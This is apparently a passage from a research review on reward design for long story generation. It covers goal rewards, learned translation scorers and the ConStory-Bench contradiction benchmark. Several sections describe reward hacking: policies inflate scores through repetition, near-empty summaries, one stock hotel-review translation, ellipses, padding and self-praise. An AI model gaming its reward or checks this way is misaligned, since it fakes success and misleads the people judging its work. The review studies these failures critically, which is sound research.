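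The last row supports the same conclusion. Combining the selector with the reward-trained GPT-2 produced the highest goal rates, but readers clearly preferred the version with slightly lower rates, so choosing between the two systems by goal rate would have meant picking the worse one.

Readers preferred the selector's stories to ordinary GPT-2's by a wide margin. Length may explain some of this preference, because a five-sentence story has ten pairs of sentences that could contradict each other, while a fifteen-sentence story has 105. The knowledge graph made little difference to readers, although Alabdulkarim and colleagues consider it the most important part of the selector.

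### What reaching the goal guarantees

A story reaches the goal when it contains a verb of the right class. Tambwekar and colleagues chose the class "admire" to represent falling in love, but "They adored the party" also counts.

The route to the goal is even less constrained. If Mara dies in one event and marries Tom two events later, the reward for the wedding is the same as if Nora had married him, because R depends only on "marry". Alabdulkarim and colleagues' knowledge graph can record that Mara is dead, but the selector learns only to predict rewards, and no reward falls when a dead character returns.

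Neither team measured entity continuity. Readers who noticed a change of identity might have let it affect their answers about plot, order and neighbouring sentences, but neither team asked about it directly. One of the selector's published stories contains the sentence "Upon seeing that Blake is not who she is, Blake goes to see Blake." The selector may not have caused this error, because another model filled in the character names afterwards. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also observed that longer stories drift from their topic "even when the verbs are still going in the direction of the goal".

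A check on characters' states addresses this more directly. *Using Language Models in Causal Story Generation* (Li, 2020) used GPT-2 to propose sentences and discarded those that broke rules about verbs, such as the rule that the object of "kill" must be alive. The method used no reinforcement learning, and readers rated the filtered stories higher than unfiltered ones for keeping to one plot and for a sensible order of events. Such rules can catch a second murder of the same victim only if the system has a correct record of who has died.

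More recent systems also tend to separate control of the plot from the writing. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, trained a small model to predict how suspenseful or funny the next passage should be. A large language model then writes six versions, and the system keeps the one closest to the prediction. This brought the stories' ups and downs 12–35% closer to those of human stories and largely preserved coherence, as rated by an LLM judge. Fine-tuning the writing model on human stories reduced coherence by up to 30%. The writing model and training method differ from those in the 2021 study, but in both, choosing among a model's outputs was safer than retraining it.

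*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate lists of characters' current states, past events and unfinished plot requirements. The model updates the lists after each chapter and removes a requirement once the story fulfils it. Even at 100,000 words, the final lists hold only about a dozen characters and fewer than ten open requirements. The writer receives the lists and the outline but not the earlier prose, so a detail that was never recorded, such as the colour of Mara's boat, can still change between chapters.

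## A learned translation scorer that let repetition through

A reward that depends only on verbs is plainly incomplete, but a scorer trained on many thousands of human ratings can also fail as a reward, even if it does well on ratings held back from its training. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. One of their scorers was correct on 99.3% of its test examples, yet under 15% of what the policy wrote was valid.

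Their experiments cover translation, summarisation and Sudoku puzzles. None of them involves stories, so what they imply for stories is an inference.

A scorer's test data normally resemble its training data, but the policy's outputs change throughout reinforcement learning. If the scorer overrates a rare kind of text, its test results hardly suffer, but the policy can learn to write that way all the time. Pang and colleagues describe three reasons a scorer may overrate bad text: its training data may contain almost no such text, people may have labelled some examples wrongly, or a harmless feature may happen to correlate with good ratings.

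The researchers started every policy from a likelihood-trained model and used a KL penalty in training. Because they wanted to demonstrate gaming, they generally chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward, not the one that gave the best text. The results therefore show that gaming can happen with ordinary methods, but not how often it does.

### Higher scores, more repetition

BLEURT is a learned scorer that compares a translation with a human reference. Its training data include human ratings from the yearly WMT translation competitions. Pang and colleagues used a small version of it, with about 30 million parameters, as the reward for a German–English translation model. The average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5.

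They then examined translations of source texts longer than 180 tokens, measuring repetition as the share of three-token runs that had already occurred in the same translation. The share was 0.12 for human translations, but it reached 0.397 in one of the model's translations, about foster children in fiction, which ended by repeating "and then, you know," many times. On these long texts, BLEURT and repetition rose together during training, even with a strong KL penalty.

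The likely reason is a gap in BLEURT's training data. Of 247,157 rated translations, only 58 (0.02%) had a repetition share above 0.4, and only about 25 (0.01%) were longer than 180 tokens. BLEURT therefore had almost no examples from which to learn that long translations should not be repetitive. Among the long translations sampled in the first 45,000 training steps, highly repetitive ones scored an average of 42.7, and those with little repetition averaged 42.3.

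A difference of 0.4 points shows that BLEURT did not penalise repetition, but it is a weak incentive to repeat. Pang and colleagues write that the policy exploited the gap. It may also have drifted into repetition because, as they mention, likelihood-trained models often already give repetitive text a high probability. The two averages also come from different source texts. A cleaner test would insert repetition into a translation and score it before and after. Pang and colleagues report no human ratings, so the shorter translations may really have improved.

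A scorer's training data can also lack short texts. In another experiment, a model had to summarise several news articles so that every article supported the summary. The scorer judged this correctly 79% of the time, but the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens. A nearly empty summary contradicts none of the articles, just as the one-word recipe "Here." had no steps in the wrong order.

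BLEURT can fail much more severely. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on scores from a larger version of BLEURT, comparing 12 candidate translations and making the better-scoring ones more probable. For English–German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell by 100%. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same German passage about a hotel's good location and helpful staff, and another 386 with a version that differs by one capital letter. BLEURT gave this passage a score of 0.87 even when the reference was "123".

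Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, and they suspect that BLEURT's training data were skewed too. For the three language pairs with English as the target, other metrics stayed steady or improved during BLEURT training. This is consistent with Pang and colleagues' German–English result, because the average over a whole test set would hardly change if only a few long translations became repetitive.

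### Wrong labels and accidental correlations

Pang and colleagues studied wrong labels using Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. They gave the policy the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid and had it write the rest. The scorer's training set held a million examples, half of them labelled valid. The researchers had deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only examples that ended in 7.

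The resulting scorer was 99.3% accurate, but when given 1,000 complete, invalid grids ending in 7, it classified every one as valid. During reinforcement learning, the share of the policy's grids that ended in 7 rose to around 85%. The average reward was above 0.8, although fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained by maximum likelihood on the same positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. Imitation reproduces a faulty pattern about as often as it occurs in the training data, here once in a thousand positive examples, whereas reinforcement learning makes the pattern more common for as long as that raises the reward.

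This is close to a worst case, because real labelling errors seldom share a feature that no correct example has. But raters of long stories could also make systematic errors. If they skim the second half, they will approve stories with late contradictions, and the scorer will learn to do the same.

The experiment on accidental correlations used correct labels. Experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each Chinese–English translation. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer to predict whether each token lay in an error-free stretch, then used it to reward the policy token by token. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, which is reasonable because ellipses are rarely errors. But the scorer rated ellipses highly almost regardless of context, and by the end of training more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained one. BLEU on the development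 data was 23.1 before this training and did not exceed 21.0 in any run.

In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct". It translated a report that 66 countries had found evidence of Zika transmission as saying that the countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would lead the policy to others that are harder to notice. Rewarding each token separately, the finest credit assignment possible, only directed the credit more precisely to the wrong tokens here.

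### Three remedies and their limits

Pang and colleagues discuss several remedies without testing them systematically. The most common is to keep the policy close to its starting model, with a KL penalty or by mixing in the likelihood loss. This did not prevent the repetition in the BLEURT experiment. It helps little when the starting model already tends to produce the fault, and it limits how much the policy can improve when human examples are scarce and the starting model is poor, which they consider likely for story generation. Choosing the strength of the penalty also requires another, more trustworthy measure of quality, because the reward itself is in doubt.

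Another option is a discriminator trained alongside the policy to tell the policy's outputs from human texts, much like the learned reward for photo-album stories. It should soon recognise a translation full of ellipses. But Pang and colleagues expect it to catch only bad outputs that are easy to identify, and contradictions between distant sentences are not easy to identify. They also note that adversarial training of text generators is difficult.

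They say it is effective to collect fresh human ratings of the policy's current outputs, retrain the scorer on them and repeat. This addresses the cause of the problem, because any bad text that scores well soon appears among the outputs that people rate. It also requires enough money for frequent rounds of good ratings, and translations may need bilingual or professional raters. If the raters share a bias, more rounds can amplify it. Rating stories of several thousand words would take much longer, and raters could still overlook a contradiction.

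*Mending the Holes* (2026) collects failures of MetricX, a more recent learned translation scorer, and reports that these failures also lead to reward gaming during reinforcement learning.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Pang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result, which they summarise as saying that no non-trivial proxy is safe from gaming. The theorem itself, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, is more conditional. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ with

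J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

Whether such policies exist depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight change to its probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If the set is finite, there is always a non-constant proxy whose ranking differs from the true one only by creating or breaking ties, so it never reverses the true order.

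*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement about finite sets. The records of how often each policy takes each action in each situation must not all lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. In that case, if the true reward ranks one policy higher, a non-constant proxy either gives the same order or reverses it.

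Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, provided the robot cannot choose rooms at random.

Even the better proxy can be hacked if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

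Text generators also choose at random, but this alone doesn't make the theorem about open sets apply to them. A network has far fewer parameters than a text has possible beginnings, so it cannot adjust its probabilities after each beginning independently of the others. The set of policies it can represent therefore contains no open set. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example with an unhackable proxy and one without, but no general rule.

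The definition is also strict, as they acknowledge. A single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to the practical question of whether training makes stories worse.

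### Short training texts, long outputs

Other learned translation scorers also lack long training examples, as BLEURT does. According to *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), developers train and test most learned translation scorers on single segments, usually about a sentence each.

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of what happens on longer texts. They took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they regarded as free of errors, and built passages from the first segment of a document, then the first two, and so on up to five. Since each step adds only correct text, the score should stay the same. In every language, all six scorers they tested gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the one-segment passages. For the reference-free version of MetricX, the drop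 was 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale that deducts 4 for a minor error.

A longer passage has more room for small, unnoticed mistakes, and one or two would explain a drop of that size. But Zhang and colleagues found that perfect translations were rarer among the longer texts in MetricX's training data. When they retrained MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, the bias shrank for passages of more than three segments. Larger versions of MetricX trained on the same data were not reliably less biased.

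MetricX scored long, correct translations too low, whereas BLEURT scored long, repetitive ones too high. A policy trained on a scorer like MetricX might learn to stop early. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) found that length also affects LLM judges, which mark fewer errors in longer texts and rank translation systems less accurately. Fine-tuning the judge or directing it to one sentence at a time largely corrected this.

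However, in *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) found that sentence-level scorers rated whole paragraphs as well as scorers trained on paragraphs did. They suggest that comparison with a reference may make the task easier, and that their data may lack some of the problems specific to paragraphs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a reference also reduced the length bias but did not remove it.

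In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) divided 30,000 pairs of answers into four groups by length, trained scorers on each group and tested them on long answers. Scorers that output a number did about equally well whichever group they had trained on, but language models that write out their verdict did better after training on longer texts. So short training texts do not always make a scorer unreliable on long ones.

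In another test, the same researchers inserted factual errors or harmful phrases into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A scorer that outputs a number handled long answers well but detected errors best near the end. GPT-4o did worse as answers grew longer, and worst when the error was in the middle. Both kinds of error are contained in a short passage, whereas detecting a dead character's return requires comparing passages that may be far apart.

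A test in *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes nearer to that case. Four language models had to choose the better of two answers based on a long document, much as a judge of a new chapter must consider the earlier ones. Most did well when the document had fewer than 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four were right less than half the time. Some of these failures were responses in the wrong format, so a failure does not always mean that the model chose the worse answer.

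For stories, the best evidence comes from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether scorers and LLM judges could pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 73.3% when the preferred story stood out mainly for fluency, but 63.4% when it stood out for coherence. The paper's own scorer, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 74.2% on fluency and 77.5% on coherence. A learned scorer can therefore be at least as accurate on coherence as on fluency, though coherence here is an overall rating, not a count of contradictions.

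## ConStory-Bench: counting contradictions in long stories

Older automatic measures of coherence do not count contradictions either. The best known is the entity grid, which Barzilay and Lapata (2005) introduced in *Modeling Local Coherence*. The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing, and each cell records whether that entity is the sentence's subject, its object, present in another role or absent. A program counts how often each transition between neighbouring sentences occurs, such as subject to subject or object to absent, and learns which patterns are typical of coherent text. In the story about Mara, her column has "subject" in all five rows, and the boat's column has object, absent, absent, object, object. Changing "sold" to "burned" leaves the grid unchanged, because it records each entity's grammatical role but not what happens to it. *What Matters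 in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compares ways of rating whole books on eight broad criteria, but a book's rating can be high or low for many reasons other than contradictions.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that counts contradictions directly. It has 2,000 story prompts and a checker, an LLM judge that must quote both sides of each contradiction it reports. On stories with planted errors, the checker found 55% of the errors, while two professional writers found at most 17%. This matters for rewards learned from human preferences, because raters cannot penalise contradictions they don't notice.

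### The prompts and the checker

Li and colleagues took stories from seven public collections and used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each as a prompt for a story of 8,000–10,000 words. Of these prompts, 751 give only a minimal plot setup, 432 call for continuing an opening, 422 for expanding an outline, and 395 for connecting a given beginning to a given ending. One prompt is for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery and runs into moose.

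The checker looks for 19 kinds of error in five categories.

| Category | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates; conflicting durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; illogical causes; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | memory; knowledge; changing skills; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | broken world rules; broken social norms; geography |
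| Facts and details | appearance; names; quantities |
| Narrative and style | point of view; tone; style |

Not all of these are contradictions. An abandoned plot element is an omission, and a sudden change of tone is mostly a local quality problem. Entity continuity falls mainly under the categories for characters and for facts and details.

The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, works in four stages. It goes through the story once for each category and extracts passages that might conflict. It then compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason they conflict. Finally, it puts these records into a standard format so that a program can count them.

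The quotations allow anyone to check a verdict, and some of the five sample verdicts that Li and colleagues publish look wrong. One is sound, because a character called Dorian has blue eyes and eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". In another, the narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker treated the first statement as ten years of hitchhiking, but it only dates the start to around 1990, so six years would be correct in a story set in 1996. A third verdict reports a shift between third and first person, although a first-person narrator could easily have written both quoted sentences.

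### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story has more room for errors, so Li and colleagues divide by length. For a story with e errors and w words, the consistency error density is

CED = e / (w / 10,000)

and a model's score is the average over its stories. Take five stories: one of 8,000 words with two errors, one of 10,000 with three, one of 6,000 with one, and two without errors, of 8,000 and 800 words. Their densities are 2.5, 3, 1.67, 0 and 0, which average 1.43. In their own worked example with these stories, Li and colleagues instead divide the six errors by the total of 32,800 words and get 1.83, which does not match their formula.

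The choice matters when a model writes some very short stories. A single error in the 800-word story would give that story a density of 12.5 and raise the average from 1.43 to 3.93, but it would raise the pooled figure only from 1.83 to 2.13.

The count is also coarser than the formula suggests. Wan and Chen report in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the released code counts how many of the 19 kinds of error occur in a story, so three separate changes of eye colour count as one error.

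Contradiction density would be a poor reward on its own. The one-word text "Here." has a density of zero, and adding 10,000 words of contradiction-free scenery to a 10,000-word story halves its density. Li and colleagues also rank the models on each prompt by w / (1 + e), where w is the word count and e is the number of contradictions, but this score can favor length over consistency. A 14,000-word story with one contradiction scores 7,000, while a flawless 6,000-word story scores 6,000.

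### Scores of the models

These are some of the scores Li and colleagues report. DOME is a system that plans and writes a story in several steps, using a memory of earlier events.

| Model or system | Average words | Errors per story | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
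| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5-Reasoning's stories were seven times as long. Many models fell far short of the requested length. More than 90% of LongAlign's stories had fewer than 1,000 words, so a single error gave such a story a density above 10. Pooling all its stories lowers LongAlign's density from 3.664 to between 1.2 and 2.7, depending on which published figures one uses.

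Factual and timeline errors were the most common. Most models did worst when the prompt gave only a minimal plot setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an error density of 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening.

All the systems in the table averaged less than one detected error per story. The checker misses many errors and the code merges others, so this low count doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that most models still struggle. The paper also gives no error density for human-written stories, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

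The benchmark compares finished models that differ in much more than their rewards, so one cannot tell from LongWriter-Zero's density of 0.669, for instance, how reinforcement learning affected that model's consistency.

The ranking covers models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-5-Reasoning is also first on the project's leaderboard, which Li and colleagues dated 5 March 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report some newer scores in *ConWriter*, for which they used the same checker in August. They had each model write at least 12,000 words for each of 20 prompts. The density was 0.079 for GPT-5.4-nano, 0.121 for GPT-5-mini and 0.204 for GPT-5. But these scores correspond to two, three and five errors in 20 stories, so the order could easily be due to chance.

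### Where the contradictions occur

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors could have grown much faster, since doubling the length of a story roughly quadruples the number of sentence pairs that could conflict. If errors grew at that rate, doubling the length would double the error density, and dividing by length would not make long and short stories comparable.

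They also recorded where a story established a fact, where it contradicted the fact, and how far apart the two passages were, all as percentages of the story's length.

| Kind of error | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Dates | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Memory | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
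| Point of view | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, the average gap is about 2,800 words for geography and 420 for point of view. The recipe reward of Bosselut and colleagues could compare only six sentences at once, far less than even the 420-word gap. A reward with a window that short would miss nearly all these errors, and catching those about places and dates would require a window covering about a third of the story.

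Li and colleagues describe the contradictions as clustering around the middle, 40% to 60% of the way through. That is earlier than one might expect, because if a story establishes a fact at 22% and is equally likely to contradict it at any later point, the contradiction should come at 61% on average. One reason may be that models repeat a fact most often soon after introducing it. The checker may also miss contradictions whose two halves are far apart, in which case the true gaps are wider than those in the table.

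Factual errors and character errors tended to occur in the same stories (a correlation of 0.30), but errors of narrative and style had almost no correlation with errors in the other categories. So a story with a steady tone and point of view is not noticeably less likely to contain factual errors.

For two Qwen models, Li and colleagues also measured entropy, or how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, by 12% for one model and 19% for the other. They suggest using high entropy to trigger a check. However, a passage that states a name or a date may have higher entropy than average even when it is correct, and the study did not compare errors with correct statements of the same kind.

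### The checker against two professional writers

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies, 200 in each of five categories. Two professional web novelists studied the list of error types, then read the stories and noted both sides of each inconsistency they found.

The checker found 550 of the planted errors (55%). The writers found 171 (17.1%) according to the paper's text, but an average of 138.5 (13.9%) according to its table. The figures below come from that table.

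| Category | Checker | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| World and setting | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| Narrative and style | 35.0% | 9.0% |
| Facts and details | 62.5% | 6.8% |

The writers did worst on facts and details, the category that covers changes in names, eye colours and quantities. The checker reported 622 errors, and 88% of them matched a planted error. Some of the other 72 may also be correct, because a model that writes a story with five deliberate inconsistencies can easily add another by accident.

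Li and colleagues conclude that the checker substantially outperforms human experts. But the writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. Even at 8,000 words each, the stories would total 1.6 million words and take about 107 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Either the stories were much shorter than the benchmark's, or the writers skimmed them. The 17% therefore shows how hurried readers perform, and a careful editor might find far more.

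The 55% doesn't measure the share of natural contradictions the checker finds, because a model planted the errors. That model may have made some more obvious than natural mistakes and others too subtle for any reader to object to. It may also have failed to plant some, and each missing error counts as a miss for both the checker and the writers.

### What this means for rewards based on preferences

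Hurried, paid readers are a realistic stand-in for the people whose preferences train a learned scorer. Suppose two stories are equally good except that one contains a contradiction, which a rater notices 17.1% of the time. If the rater picks at random when they miss it, they prefer the consistent story in 0.171 + 0.829/2, or about 59%, of comparisons.

Scorers that learn from preferences usually relate the rewards r of two texts to the probability that a rater prefers text A to text B as follows:

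P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

To reproduce a 59% preference, the scorer must score the consistent story about 0.35 higher. If raters notice a clumsy passage 90% of the time, they prefer the story without it in 95% of comparisons, which requires a gap of 2.94. The clumsy passage therefore lowers the reward more than eight times as much as the contradiction does. A policy that could fix only one of these faults would gain far more reward by polishing the prose, even though raters would object to both if they noticed them.

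Raters who only have to pick the better story may catch fewer errors than these writers, who were looking for them. Still, human preferences lean towards consistent stories, and a scorer can learn a weak preference from enough examples, as the StoryAlign scorer's accuracy on coherence suggests. Rewards based on human preferences can therefore penalise contradictions, but probably much too lightly. This is one argument for telling an LLM judge explicitly what to check, as later rubric-based rewards do.

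### Stories too long for one judgment

LLM judges miss contradictions too, and they may miss more of them as stories get longer. In September 2026, Wan and Chen reported contradiction densities for complete stories by an early version of their own writing system. The density of all reported contradictions fell from 1.78 at 20,000 words to 1.32 at 50,000 and 0.91 at 100,000. The judge reported about 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story at those lengths, so it found only two and a half times as many in five times as much text. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge, which cannot list every contradiction in so long a text. The falling density therefore may not mean that the longer stories were more consistent.

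They solve this by scoring a window of roughly fixed size. They insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. The judge receives the whole story but reports a contradiction only if its later half comes after the marker. If Mara burns her boat in chapter 2 of a 40-chapter novel, the error counts if she sails it in chapter 39 but not if she sails it in chapter 12. The score therefore excludes contradictions that are complete before the window starts, except for abandoned plot elements, which the judge looks for throughout the story.

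Limiting what the judge has to report does not help if it cannot recall early chapters. Wan and Chen tested recall by inserting 120 pairs of explicitly contradictory statements into stories, with the statements in a pair up to about 101,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions but put one in the wrong category. A weaker judge had found 93% at 10,000–20,000 words but only 53% at 50,000–100,000. How much a judge misses in long texts therefore depends heavily on the model.

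The judge also reported too many contradictions in the test. Of 24 inserted pairs that did not contradict each other, it reported six as contradictions of the type under test. It listed each real contradiction under an average of about four kinds of error, so even the count of kinds can include the same mistake several times.

Scores from different judges are not comparable. In Li, Yang and colleagues' test, with o4-mini as the judge, stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote without any added system had an error density of 0.66. In Wan and Chen's test, which counted kinds of error, the same model had a density of 6.2. The prompts and lengths also differed, but hardly enough to explain a ninefold gap. The range from 0.113 to 3.664 in ConStory-Bench should therefore be used only to compare models under that benchmark's checker.

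### Keeping a record of the story's state

Developers can also try to reduce contradictions without further training. Two systems from 2026 do this by giving the language model an explicit record of what is true in the story.

ConWriter, the system of Li, Yang and colleagues, writes one scene at a time and keeps a record of the story. A fixed part of the record holds the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' lasting traits. A second part changes with the story and holds past events, relationships, the timeline and the current state of each person and object. Before each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. For example, if Mara sails her boat in a scene, she must already have one. If the draft breaks a condition, the system rewrites the sentences at fault and checks again. It updates the record only after the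 scene passes.

| Model and minimum length | Density without ConWriter | Density with ConWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 3,000 words | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 12,000 | 0.330 | 0.163 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3,000 | 1.066 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12,000 | 0.660 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 12,000 | 0.079 | 0.032 |

The reductions are large, between 51% and 87%, but each score comes from only 20 stories. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the scores correspond to one error without ConWriter and one with it. The density fell by 79% because the error with ConWriter was in a story of about 14,000 words. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, where the stories were of similar length and the errors fell from 16 to 8.

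The checks use many tokens. In a comparison of five stories per model, ConWriter used three times as many tokens as direct generation with Qwen3.5-Plus and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. With GPT-5 as the writer, ConWriter was unreliable at both 6,000 and 12,000 words because the model either failed to fix the reported errors or fixed them but missed the required length. Li, Yang and colleagues measured only consistency, so the repairs may have made the prose worse.

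Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps the lists of character states, past events and unfinished plot requirements described earlier. The model can also search or reread earlier chapters. Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a simpler method in which the model rewrites a summary of the whole story after each chapter. Both methods followed the same outlines. The table gives the density of all reported contradictions in the final window.

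| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna: summary | GPT-5.6 Luna: NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.70 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no clear difference at 10,000 words but reduced the density by 23% at 100,000. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the density by 39% at 100,000 words. Wan and Chen used an LLM judge, but no human readers, to compare writing quality. The judge rated NSTAgent's stories slightly higher in most comparisons, so there was no sign that improving consistency made the style worse.

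Their examples show how a summary loses facts. In one story, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. By chapter 36 the summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. NSTAgent's separate entries are less prone to this drift, but they can also preserve mistakes. In another story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane partway through. The model entered the new name in the record, and the chapters that followed kept it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in that story, compared with six in the version written from a summary.

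The record was also only one of the reasons for the improvement. At 20,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the record raised the density from 8.35 to 9.40, while removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.79.

In a small additional experiment, Wan and Chen did train a model with a reward that covers consistency. They used GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote one chapter at a time with NSTAgent's tools. A chapter of the wrong length, or one the model failed to complete properly, earned nothing. Otherwise the reward was

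R = ¼C + ¼Q + ½S

where LLM judges scored the chapter's consistency with earlier chapters (C), its writing quality (Q) and the accuracy of the update to the record (S), each from 0 to 1. After 48 training steps, the density of contradictions in 10,000-word stories had fallen from 15.6 to 12.1, and writing quality had risen from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. After 16 steps, however, the density had been higher than at the start, and the result comes from a single training run and 20 prompts. Wan and Chen did not train a second model without C in the reward, so the improvement may have come from better record-keeping or better writing in general.

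## LongWriter-Zero and Writing-Zero: reward models that score the whole text

A reward model that scores a whole text at once could, in principle, penalise a contradiction between the first page and the last. Two systems used such rewards, but in both projects a policy still learned to raise its score without writing better. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of thousands of words and found that it padded them with reworded copies of its own passages. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more than a fifth of one policy's output explained or praised its own answer.

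### Rewards for length, writing and format

Wu and colleagues wanted an alternative to imitating long texts written by other models. They argue that maximum-likelihood training gives no explicit signal about coherence across a whole text. They used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-32B on long-form writing requests from real chatbot users. Outputs could be up to 14,000 tokens long, and the training used no KL penalty.

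Every output received three rewards. For the length reward, another language model first estimated a suitable range for the request, from L_low to L_up words. A text of n words gets 1 if it falls within the range and n / L_low if it is too short. If it is too long, it gets

(L_max − n) / (L_max − L_up)

which falls to zero at the maximum length L_max. A request for a 3,000-word essay has a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 1,350 words gets 0.5.

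The writing reward comes from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of texts that people had ranked. It gives each text a single score meant to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format reward checks that the output consists of one planning section followed by one answer, and penalises repeated content. Wu and colleagues considered this penalty especially important because a model can easily reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

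They normalise each reward within the group of outputs for the same prompt and then take the average:

A = ⅓ (A_length + A_write + A_format)

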